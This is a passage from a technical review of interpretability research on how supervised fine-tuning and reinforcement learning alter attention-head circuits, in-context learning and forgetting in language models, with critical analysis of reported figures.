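Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, objected that the earlier studies used tasks the base model already did well, or fine-tuned on general data. They fine-tuned models on arithmetic tasks that the models initially did badly. Accuracy on one set of addition and subtraction problems rose from 18.3% to about 80%. Between checkpoints, the connections in the circuit changed two to three times as fast as the components. The heads stayed largely the same, but the paths of information between them changed.

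That contrast comes partly from the method. A head stays in a circuit as long as at least one of its important connections does, so a list of heads will tend to look more stable than a list of connections.

Two unrelated tasks in a model can also share many heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that even the circuits for addition and ARC, a set of science questions, shared components, whereas circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks. Prakash and colleagues' overlap of 54 of 72 heads would be easier to interpret if we knew how many heads box tracking shares with an unrelated task in Llama-7B. Their patching tests partly make up for this missing comparison by showing that the shared heads still carried information about positions and objects.

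The size of a circuit can change even when a model is trained to keep its behaviour fixed. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) repeatedly removed weak connections and trained a small adapter to reproduce the original model's outputs using only the connections that remained. On the task with Mary and John, this left 24 heads, 17 of them with known roles. A circuit found by searching the unchanged model needed 61 heads for similar accuracy. A change in circuit size is therefore poor evidence that the model has gained or lost an ability.

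### Training on something else

Few-shot accuracy usually falls after training on other tasks, as it did after Jiang and colleagues' sentiment sequence. Prakash and colleagues chose models whose box tracking was already known to improve after training on arithmetic, so their study can explain an improvement but can't show how often fine-tuning does harm. Arithmetic requires a model to look up exact numbers in the prompt, so the training may have exercised the same heads that box tracking uses.

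Chhabra and colleagues' tests of general fine-tuning are closer to the few-shot case. They used versions of GPT-2 that others had tuned. The logit difference was 5.39 in the model tuned on instructions, 4.5 in the one tuned on mathematical papers and 3.46 in the one tuned on Wikipedia text, compared with about 3.56 in the original. The circuits they found were about the same size and accounted for 97–100% of performance. So unrelated training barely changed this ability or strengthened it, although GPT-2 starts with a comfortable margin on this task.

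Induction heads can also survive a change of training text. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) followed a model whose pretraining moved from one collection of web text to another. The same five induction heads remained, and their selectivity hardly changed over 8,000 further steps. The paper acknowledges that a more distant shift, such as to code, might have had a different effect. Induction also remains useful for predicting ordinary web text, because names and phrases recur in it. Using earlier parts of the prompt helps much less when a model is trained on short sentiment prompts with a few fixed answers.

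The corrupted sentences suggest that training a mechanism to give wrong answers has a different effect from training that leaves it unused. The first kind reversed GPT-2's behaviour within five passes. The sentences without a repeated subject are closer to the second kind, and they did no visible harm. If few-shot learning worked the same way, tuning without demonstrations should leave it intact, but in Jiang and colleagues' models it often did not. Either the few-shot mechanism is more fragile than the name circuit, or the new task interferes with it in a way that those sentences did not interfere with the name circuit.

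## Small transformers whose mechanism is known in full

Those two explanations are hard to tell apart in GPT-2 or Llama, because researchers have to find the circuit first and can't be sure they have found all of it. This is easier in small transformers, where researchers can write the original algorithm into the weights, or choose a task with so few solutions that they can work out which one the model uses. After fine-tuning, they can look for the same computation directly. But the tasks are artificial, and in the earliest of these studies the models didn't learn from demonstrations at all.

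### Counting a's, then b's

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) used two kinds of model in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They made the first with Tracr, which turns a short program into transformer weights. Their program counted the letter "a" in a string, and the resulting model had three layers with one head each. The second kind had six layers and about 3 million parameters, and learned several tasks from strings generated by an artificial grammar. Each string began with tokens that named the task, such as "count" and "a".

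Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned both kinds of model to count b's. In some of the training data, the number of b's exceeded the number of a's by a fixed amount, so a model could get the right answer by counting a's as before and adding a constant. They call a small added step like this a wrapper.

The compiled models used this shortcut when it worked on all the tuning data. After tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, one model gave the correct number of b's for 98.3% of test strings with the fixed difference, but for only 0.2% of strings without it. In models tuned on such data, setting a single weight to zero could raise accuracy at counting a's by more than 60 percentage points. Part of that effect comes from compiling the models with Tracr, which produces very sparse weights, so one weight can matter far more than it would in a trained model.

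In the grammar-trained models, zeroing 5 to 15 neurons (rows of a weight matrix) restored the ability to count a's and lowered accuracy at counting b's. Jain and colleagues used correct answers to the old task to choose the neurons whose removal should most reduce the error on it. Still, zeroing a dozen rows can do little to teach a model to count from scratch. Running the same procedure on a model that had never counted a's would measure how much of the ability the procedure itself can create.

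Linear probes could usually read the number of a's from the tuned models' layers about as well as from the original model's. The pruning results add evidence that the tuned models could still use the count.

In another experiment, Jain and colleagues found something similar to Jiang and colleagues' claim that tuning changes which task a prompt activates. They gave a model three tokens that all meant "count". In pretraining, the first token appeared with a, b and c, and the other two only with a. They then tuned the model to count b's using the first token. The tuned model failed to count a's when given that token, but it still counted them perfectly when given either of the others, as long as b had been common enough in pretraining.

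### When the original computation changed

How much of the old behaviour survived depended on the learning rate and on how familiar the models already were with the new task. The table gives the grammar-trained models' accuracy at counting a's after 10,000 steps of tuning on b's, tested on strings without the fixed difference. Their accuracy before tuning was about 100%. The pretraining learning rate was $10^{-3}$.

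| Share of b in pretraining | Fixed difference in tuning data | Rate $10^{-6}$ | Rate $10^{-5}$ | Rate $10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Never | 29.0 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| 0.1% | Always | 2.3 | 17.5 | 15.2 |
| 30% | Never | 99.9 | 97.5 | 14.7 |
| 30% | Always | 97.6 | 41.2 | 19.0 |

Accuracy stayed high only in models that had often seen b in pretraining. These models already counted b's with 99.9% accuracy, so they had little left to learn. Models that had rarely seen b lost the old behaviour at every learning rate.

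Pruning showed which abilities were hidden and which were damaged. In the models that had rarely seen b, it restored the counting of a's after tuning at the lowest rate, whatever the tuning data. At the middle rate, it did so only if some of the data had the fixed difference, and at the highest rate only if all of it did. The computation therefore still works despite the 29.0 in the first row, while the 9.5 probably reflects real damage. Much of the evidence for wrappers thus depends on the fixed difference, which is artificial because ordinary fine-tuning text seldom lets a model solve a new task by adding a constant to the answer to an old one.

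Retraining on the old task is a more lenient test. Models that had often seen b counted a's again within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely seen b took about 3,000. A model that had only ever counted b's took about 4,500 steps to learn a's and needed a higher learning rate. The gap between 4,500 steps and 1,000 or fewer is good evidence that something survived, but the gap between 4,500 and 3,000 is modest. Jain and colleagues also trained models to give the number of b's when asked for a's, which resembles training on Chhabra and colleagues' corrupted sentences. Those models relearned the old task about as fast as the others, so training on wrong answers did no more lasting harm here than training on a different question.

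A second compiled program lost its original algorithm when tuned at high learning rates. It sorts the letters of a string in its first layer and reads off the fifth largest in its last. Jain and colleagues tuned it to report a different rank. At a learning rate of 0.0001, only the reading step changed, and the model scored 91.1% on the new task. At 0.001 and 0.01, tuning distorted the sort, and accuracy was 28.5% and 52.6% respectively. At 0.1, tuning destroyed the sort, yet accuracy reached 99.3%, presumably through a new algorithm. A model can therefore score well on the new task whether tuning reuses the old mechanism or destroys it.

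To test the account on ordinary language, they pretrained 91-million-parameter models on children's stories and tuned them to stop writing plot twists. One method cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a model pretrained without twists. After 30 steps of retraining on stories with twists, the share was 56% in the tuned model and 31% in the model pretrained without them. Nearly all the percentages in this comparison are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was measured on just 16 stories. In the training curves, which are better evidence, the tuned models' prediction error on stories with twists fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the other model never reached.

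### Two copying rules learned from demonstrations

In the experiments above, the model either had only one task or was given a token or an instruction that identified the task. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small models that had to infer the task from the prompt. Each prompt contains four strings of five random symbols, each followed by a label, and then a fifth string without a label. Within a prompt, the label is either always the string's first symbol or always its last. After "kqzbn:k" and "fhdsi:f", for instance, the answer for "jaegm" is "j".

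They trained two-layer transformers on two mixes of these rules. The balanced mix was half copy-first and half copy-last throughout, while the imbalanced mix began with 90% copy-last and moved gradually to an even split. All 100 models trained on the imbalanced mix learned both rules, compared with 22 of 100 trained on the balanced mix. The other 78 memorised their training prompts and gave the first or last symbol roughly at random on new prompts.

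Bruijns and colleagues next fine-tuned the models to answer one of the rules with a refusal token, while 10% of the tuning data still had normal answers for the other rule. The imbalanced models rarely refused the rule they were meant to keep. The balanced models often refused it early in the tuning but later recovered. This comparison includes only models that had learned both rules, so the balanced group's failures to learn them don't explain the difference.

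Before the tuning, activations for the two rules near the end of the network were almost the same in balanced models and close to orthogonal in imbalanced ones. This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that performance on a test task falls more when its function vector is less similar to that of the new task, but the tuning had different requirements. To refuse one rule and obey the other, a model has to tell them apart, which is hard if their activations are nearly identical. Jiang and colleagues' models had to learn a new task, and nothing in their training required them to distinguish it from the test tasks.

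The change in the mix over time may not matter. Five models trained on a constant mix of 15% copy-first and 85% copy-last all learned both rules, and fine-tuning them also did little harm to the rule they were meant to keep.

### What restoring queries, keys and values recovered

To find where the models carry the rule, Bruijns and colleagues relabelled the demonstrations in a prompt according to the other rule, which made the model switch its answer. They then used activation patching to restore one part of the second layer from the original run. The table gives the percentage of the lost accuracy that each patch recovered.

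| Restored in layer 2 | Imbalanced, copy-first | Imbalanced, copy-last | Balanced, copy-first | Balanced, copy-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Keys | 81.2 | 39.0 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| Values | 19.7 | 19.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Keys and values | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Input to the feed-forward block | 54.9 | 89.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In the balanced models, the keys carry almost all the information about the rule. The demonstrations change where the last token attends, and the information it reads there does not need correcting. Damage to these keys would therefore affect both rules. The imbalanced models use more than one pathway, but their results vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of 21 to 37 points.

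Fine-tuning attached refusal to the parts the model already used to recognise the rule. In tuned balanced models, patching in the keys from a prompt for the refused rule was enough to make the model refuse, while in imbalanced models the values and the feed-forward block also contributed.

When Bruijns and colleagues mean-ablated the second layer's attention in the imbalanced models, accuracy fell to 2.06% on copy-first but stayed at 99.1% on copy-last. Copy-last evidently doesn't need that attention block, even though restoring the block's keys and values recovers copy-last completely. They explain that the block can do the task but isn't needed for it, because the first layer has already written the last symbol into the residual stream, where the second feed-forward block can read it. Neither ablation nor patching alone therefore shows which route the model normally uses.

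The 99.1% also calls for caution for another reason. With 50 possible symbols, the first and last symbols of a random string are the same 2% of the time. A model that always copied the last symbol, whatever the demonstrations showed, would therefore score about 2% on copy-first and 100% on copy-last, nearly the same as the ablated imbalanced models. Those models had probably stopped inferring the rule from the demonstrations and were using the one they had learned first. Ablated balanced models scored 51.9% and 42.9%, roughly what they would get by choosing between the first and last symbols at random. On this interpretation, both kinds of model need the second attention block to decide between the rules, but only the imbalanced ones have a default.

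The link between separate circuits and selective tuning may also depend on the models being small. Bruijns and colleagues repeated the experiment with many training settings and measured how far each model's parts specialised in one rule. In two-layer models, specialisation correlated at −0.70 with the highest rate of mistaken refusals. In four-layer models, the correlation was only −0.21, so specialisation accounted for about 4% of the variation, compared with about half in two-layer models.

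Bruijns and colleagues also tried an artificial language of short personal profiles with rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". The model learns the rules during training, and the prompt supplies only the condition. In one group of four-layer models, 40% of the pretraining data broke the rules throughout. In the other, the share rose from 5% to 80%, with the same total amount of rule-breaking data. They then fine-tuned both groups only on profiles that followed the rules. Both almost stopped breaking the rules in freely generated text, but on prompts chosen to trigger a rule, the second group broke it less often. That group relied more on first-layer attention from the last token to the condition. When the share fell from 80% to 5% instead, the fine-tuned models did as badly as models that had seen 80% throughout, so neither later data nor fine-tuning removed the effect of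 early training.

### Fine-tuning that creates in-context recall

Fine-tuning can also build an in-context ability that pretraining didn't produce. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) uses test prompts of the form "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,", where the answer is "Greece". The model has to infer from the demonstrations that it should name a country, then recall the right one from its weights.

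Vasudeva and colleagues pretrained a two-layer transformer on artificial text about 256 subjects, each with eight attributes. Filler words came between a subject and its attribute, and their statistics depended on the type of attribute, much as "is located in" signals a place. The model learned the facts but scored close to zero on test prompts without filler. After fine-tuning on filler-free prompts about half of the subjects, it learned to answer for the other half too. Fine-tuning on prompts with one to five filler words also worked, even though the test prompts had none.

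The tuned model formed task vectors in its second attention layer. The vectors for different attribute types became easier to tell apart with more demonstrations in the prompt. Mixing in another type's vector moved the model's answer towards that type. When the filler statistics were more distinct in pretraining, the vectors were better separated and a smaller share of the other vector was enough to move the answer.

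To see how the heads change, Vasudeva and colleagues turned to a simpler model with a single attention layer and three heads, and text in which one token names the attribute type. Two heads produce the answer after pretraining. The relation head attends to the type token and promotes every attribute of that type. The subject head attends to the subject and suppresses every attribute that doesn't belong to it. If $U_\ell$ is the set of attributes of type $\ell$ and $A_s$ the set of attributes of subject $s$, the score of an attribute $u$ is

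$$\mathbf 1[u\in U_\ell]-\mathbf 1[u\notin A_s]$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For the Parthenon's country, "Greece" scores 1. "Italy" scores 0, as does the year the Parthenon was built, and the year the Colosseum was built scores −1.

Fine-tuning reuses both heads. The subject head's value and output weights, which hold the facts, don't need to change, and its query-key weights only have to learn to pick out the last subject. The relation head changes more, because the test prompts contain no type token. In the theoretical analysis, its value and output weights change first, learning to map each attribute to all the others of its type. Its query-key weights get no gradient until that has happened, and then learn to attend to the attributes in the demonstrations. In Lee and colleagues' linear model, the value weights also have to change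 first, but the change in query-key weights destroys in-context learning instead of creating it. The difference is that their training prompts contain no demonstrations. Fine-tuning adds new terms to the relation head's weights without deleting the old ones, so the head can still respond to type tokens.

Pretraining therefore had to supply the facts and a head that already grouped attributes by type. Because subjects share attributes, the fine-tuning data had to cover most of the attributes but not most of the subjects. The effect of the amount of pretraining is less clear. The two-layer model did better with more pretraining subjects, but tuning normally used half of all subjects, so the tuning set may have grown as well. With 32 or 64 tuning subjects, the one-layer model did worse after pretraining on 2,048 subjects than on 256. Vasudeva and colleagues also note that a different random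 seed can produce a subject head that promotes the right attributes instead of suppressing the wrong ones.

### Recall when the answers are ambiguous

In that data, each attribute belongs to only one type, so "Canada" alone shows that the question is about countries. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) removes this clue. In its data, a city can be someone's birthplace or workplace, so the model has to check which person goes with which city. The model has one attention head followed by a feed-forward block that stores the facts and stays frozen during fine-tuning. The model first outputs the relation, such as "was born in", and then the answer.

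Take the prompt "Alice → New York, Bob → Chicago, Jack →". At first, the head attends equally to all six tokens, including the query and the end marker. In the simplest case that Huang and colleagues analyse, training then goes through two stages:

1. The head learns to ignore the query and the end marker when it infers the relation, and attends equally to the other four tokens. It still can't distinguish the right relation from one that links Alice to Chicago and Bob to New York, because both involve the same two people and the same two cities.
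2. A small random change makes the head attend slightly more to one pair than to the other, and training enlarges the difference. The two tokens within each pair end up with equal weight.

If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the attention on Alice and New York, and $v_3$ and $v_4$ the attention on Bob and Chicago, the right relation beats the swapped one by an amount proportional to

$$(v_1-v_3)(v_2-v_4)$$

This is zero when all four weights are equal and positive when both members of one pair get more attention than their counterparts. Finding the answer once the relation is known is easier. The head has to attend to Jack, which it learns to do by the end of the first stage.

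Huang and colleagues prove that the number of tuning examples needed grows very slowly with the number of stored facts. In their experiments, eight examples were often enough. This result depends on training data that gives the correct relation as an intermediate step, which ordinary fine-tuning data seldom does. Without that step, the version of the model in the proof can't get more than a third of the answers right. Pretraining also has to store each fact so that the model can recover the relation from a person and a city, as well as the city from a person and a relation. The same attention pattern appeared when they trained the feed-forward block on the facts instead of constructing it. However, they still froze the block during fine-tuning, which kept the stored facts from being overwritten, so the experiment doesn't test whether fine-tuning would have damaged them.

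In the proof, the resulting head's attention depends only on each token's position. The head doesn't search for an earlier match, so it isn't an induction head and would get a low prefix-matching score. A researcher who counted induction heads before and after this fine-tuning could miss the new mechanism.

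## Heads retained after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning

Most of the training described so far was supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce answers written in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Reinforcement learning often does less damage to a model's earlier abilities, and Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for the reason in the attention heads. After training on science questions, the model trained with reinforcement learning kept 68% of the heads in the base model's circuit, while the supervised model kept 52%. But the circuits are so large that choosing heads at random would have kept about half. They are also circuits for answering chemistry questions, not for learning from demonstrations.

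### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning preserves a model's earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does than there is for why. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with dozens of settings, and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. Scores on six benchmarks of earlier abilities, including HellaSwag and MMLU, hardly changed as the model improved at the new task through reinforcement learning, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics.

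The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the base model's:

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\tau}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the new task $\tau$, $\pi_0$ is the base model, and $\pi$ is the tuned model. A quadratic function of this quantity accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier. In the classifier, no measure of change in the weights or activations accounted for more than 58%.

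The classifier had to show whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the untrained-for-parity model gives "4" a probability of 60%, "2" 10% and "9" 30%. Reinforcement learning rewards "4" and "2" equally, so it can reach perfect accuracy by scaling both up, to 86% and 14%. That solution has a divergence of 0.36 from the starting point. A supervised label of "2" also gives perfect accuracy, but at a divergence of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the closest perfect solution. (The theorem, like this example, measures divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above. In the classifier, that version predicted forgetting almost as well.)

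If this is right, supervised fine-tuning should do no more harm than reinforcement learning when the training answers are already close to the model's own. In the classifier, supervised training on the labels with the smallest possible divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry questions, reinforcing correct answers without penalising wrong ones did about as well as the full reinforcement learning method. Forgetting seems to depend on whether the model trains on answers it was already fairly likely to give.

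Later tests of the rule have had mixed results. The 2026 paper *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* compared divergence with forgetting in two larger models. The correlation was moderately positive for one training dataset but often negative for another. Each correlation was based on only six tuned models.

Reinforcement learning also does not always make the new skill itself more durable than supervised fine-tuning does. In *Mind the Domain Gap*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B mathematics by each of these methods, then gave both versions the same further supervised training. After training on incorrect mathematical solutions, both kept about half of their mathematics accuracy. After training on summaries, the reinforcement-learned version kept 95.0% and the supervised one 72.6%, so the advantage of reinforcement learning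 depended on what the model learned next.

Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism by which a larger divergence on the new task damages old abilities. Rojas Nunez and colleagues tried to find it, using the same base model and chemistry questions from the same collection.

### Selecting heads with learned masks

Their method is a form of activation patching that tests all the heads together. It starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as which letter marks the right answer, which molecule the question concerns, or what kind of question it is. While the model reads one prompt, each head's output $a_h$ is mixed with its output $a'_h$ from the other:

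$$\tilde a_h=(1-m_h)\,a_h+m_h\,a'_h$$

The mask $m_h$ is a number between 0 and 1. Gradient descent then adjusts the masks, leaving the model's weights alone, to minimise

$$-\log P(y'\mid x,\tilde a)+\lambda\sum_h m_h$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y'$ the answer that the swap should produce. The first term favours masks that change the answer as intended, and the second adds a cost for every head used. Training gradually pushes the masks towards 0 or 1, and the heads that end near 1 form the circuit.

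Rojas Nunez and colleagues ran this search separately in the base model, the supervised fine-tuned model and the model trained with reinforcement learning. The last column of the table gives the share of the base circuit that an equally large random set of heads would contain on average.

| Model | Heads in circuit (of 576) | Base heads kept | Kept by a random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 297 | – | – |
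| Supervised | about 265 | 52% | 46% |
| Reinforcement-learned | about 296 | 68% | 51% |

The paper also reports retention during training. The supervised model kept 63.5% of the base heads after one pass over the data and 59.0% after two. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept 69.8%, then 72.5%. The paper describes these as the runs that produced its high-scoring models, but doesn't explain why they end at 59.0% and 72.5% instead of the 52% and 68% reported for those models.

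The share of original heads retained rose from 69.8% to 72.5% with continued reinforcement learning, which led Rojas Nunez and colleagues to suggest that this training can restore parts of a circuit. But their score for the circuit's causal influence on the answer fell from 15.8 to 10.6 over the same period, and from 10.4 to 6.3 in the supervised model.

They found no sign that either method changed the most important heads most. In the supervised model, the correlation between a head's importance and the change in its mask was −0.125, with a p-value of 0.12. Those two figures imply a sample of about 155 heads, which is close to the number shared by the base and supervised circuits. The test may therefore have left out the heads of most interest, those that supervised training removed from the circuit.

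### How much of the overlap is chance

A random set of $n$ heads contains any given head with probability $n/576$, so a random set the size of the supervised model's circuit (265 heads) would include 46% of the base circuit on average, and one the size of the reinforcement-learned model's circuit (296 heads) would include 51%. Both figures have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The supervised model kept 52% of the base circuit, about three standard deviations above chance, and the reinforcement-learned model kept 68%, about eight above. Neither result looks purely random, but the supervised model kept only about 18 more of the original heads than a random set would. About 5 points of the 16-point gap between the models arise because the reinforcement-learned model has the larger circuit.

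The true chance level is probably higher, because unrelated tasks can share many heads. As with box tracking, the overlap with a circuit for an unrelated task would be a fairer comparison. That comparison matters more here than for box tracking, because the box-tracking circuit used only 67 of Llama-7B's 1,024 heads.

It is also unclear how many heads two searches of the same model would share, because, as with Adila and colleagues' head counts, the search was not repeated on the unchanged base model. A search that selects half of the model probably includes many heads with small or interchangeable effects. If two searches of the base model agreed on only 70% of heads, a retention of 68% would mean that almost nothing had changed.

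Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, show how much repeated training runs can differ. They mapped which internal features of Qwen3-1.7B tend to be active together, then measured the distance between maps on a scale from 0 to 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the maps were 0.057 to 0.062 from the base model's, while maps from runs with different random seeds were 0.034 to 0.038 from one another. After light reinforcement learning, the tuned models were no further from the base model than from one another, although they had learned their task. This is consistent with reinforcement learning changing the model less than supervised fine-tuning does, but the study measured features rather than heads, and it may have missed a change. Rojas Nunez and colleagues report one model of each kind, with no repeated runs.

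### What the comparison can explain

According to their methods section, Rojas Nunez and colleagues began reinforcement learning from the supervised model. They therefore compared supervised fine-tuning with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, but their graph of the training runs shows both methods starting at 100% retention. If reinforcement learning began from the supervised model in the table, it raised the overlap from 52% to 68%, a net return of nearly 50 heads. It would then have recovered heads rather than preserved them, which would suggest that those heads could still perform their original function after supervised training. If it began from a less heavily trained supervised model, the two models may differ partly in how much supervised training they received. Starting both methods from the base model and matching their accuracy on the new task would separate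 these possibilities.

The same ambiguity affects their most surprising finding, that the reinforcement-learned model's outputs diverged more from the base model's even though it kept more heads. They take this as evidence that output divergence can be a poor guide to internal forgetting. But a model that has had a second round of training might well diverge more. They also measured divergence on the older benchmarks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' rule concerns the new task, so the finding doesn't contradict that rule. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that there is a limit to how much performance on an old task can fall, and that this limit rises with divergence on that task. A large divergence therefore allows a large loss but doesn't require one. Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report the divergences or the scores on the older benchmarks, so readers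 can't check how closely either followed the loss of heads.

Their circuit is also the wrong one for explaining the loss of older abilities. It answers chemistry questions, the task on which they trained the models, and they didn't search for the circuits behind HellaSwag or the other benchmarks. Training could reorganise the chemistry heads without affecting the rest of the model, or damage other parts while preserving those heads. Swapping the answer letters tests whether the model reads information from its prompt, but the model doesn't have to infer a task from demonstrations. The overlap figures therefore aren't direct evidence about induction heads or function-vector heads.

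### Other comparisons of heads

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Rojas Nunez and colleagues) compared reinforcement learning with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, all starting from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and found almost no difference in which heads were retained. The paper examined heads that make a model follow its prompt when the prompt contradicts a fact the model has memorized. The eight heads with the largest causal effects were the same in the starting model and after each kind of training. Two random sets of eight heads would share 0.1 heads on average, and the top eight heads for recalling facts shared none with the starting model's top eight for following the prompt.

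These results can both be true, because the few heads with the largest effects may stay in place while many weaker ones move in and out of a list of nearly 300. The reinforcement learning also improved the question-answering score it rewarded but hardly changed how often the model followed its prompt. Supervised training on conflicting facts did change that behaviour in the 1.5B model, but its top heads also stayed largely the same.

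Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, searched for circuits every 100 steps while they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning added many heads, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most stayed in the circuit until training ended. Reinforcement learning added fewer, and these joined and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell. In Llama-3.2-1B, reinforcement learning added many more heads after step 500, a pattern closer to supervised fine-tuning. Park and colleagues suggest that Llama had more mathematics to learn. If so, the number of heads that change may depend on how much the model has to learn as well as on the training method.

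Removing about ten of the heads that had appeared during supervised fine-tuning brought most benchmark scores close to zero. This doesn't show that those heads specialise in reasoning, because removing heads from a circuit for trivia questions also reduced all four mathematics and science scores to zero in a separate model of the same size, trained on another model's reasoning.

A list of top heads can also change almost completely between two reinforcement-learned models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) measured the effect of every head in one dense and one 75%-sparse checkpoint on nine tasks. The average overlap between the two top-ten lists for each task, as a share of all heads on either list, was 0.00585. This corresponds to one shared head in total across the nine tasks, about what chance would give with 1,024 heads. The difference in sparsity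 may account for much of the change.

### Learning from the prompt after each kind of training

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, compared how supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning affect in-context learning. Each prompt gave Qwen3-8B up to 49 pairs of numbers from an unknown function and asked for the output at a new input. They used LoRA to tune the model on smooth functions. Supervised training used the correct outputs as targets, while reinforcement learning rewarded predictions close to them. Both methods reduced the error on new smooth functions at every number of pairs.

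Akata and colleagues also tested how well the models' predictions fitted different assumptions about smoothness. Reinforcement learning improved the fit by similar amounts whether the demonstrations came from smooth or rough functions. Supervised fine-tuning often made it worse on rough ones, which they interpret as a sign of overfitting to the training functions. This suggests that reinforcement learning has an advantage outside the trained domain, but the measure is indirect and, as they acknowledge, tends to favour rougher functions. Both methods also used training prompts that contained demonstrations, whereas Lee and colleagues' linear model lost the matching when it was trained without them.

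Supervised fine-tuning can make a model better at using information in its prompt, and reinforcement learning can make it worse. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested OLMo-2-7B on recalling information from earlier in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning reduced failures from 194 to 58 out of 400, and the later preference training and reinforcement learning reduced them only slightly more, to 48. In a separate run, Olmo-3-7B received reinforcement learning on code without supervised fine-tuning first. Over 2,400 steps, its recall accuracy in one test setting fell from 0.590 to 0.510, but the accuracy of a probe for the same information showed no clear trend. The model may have kept the information but become worse at using it.
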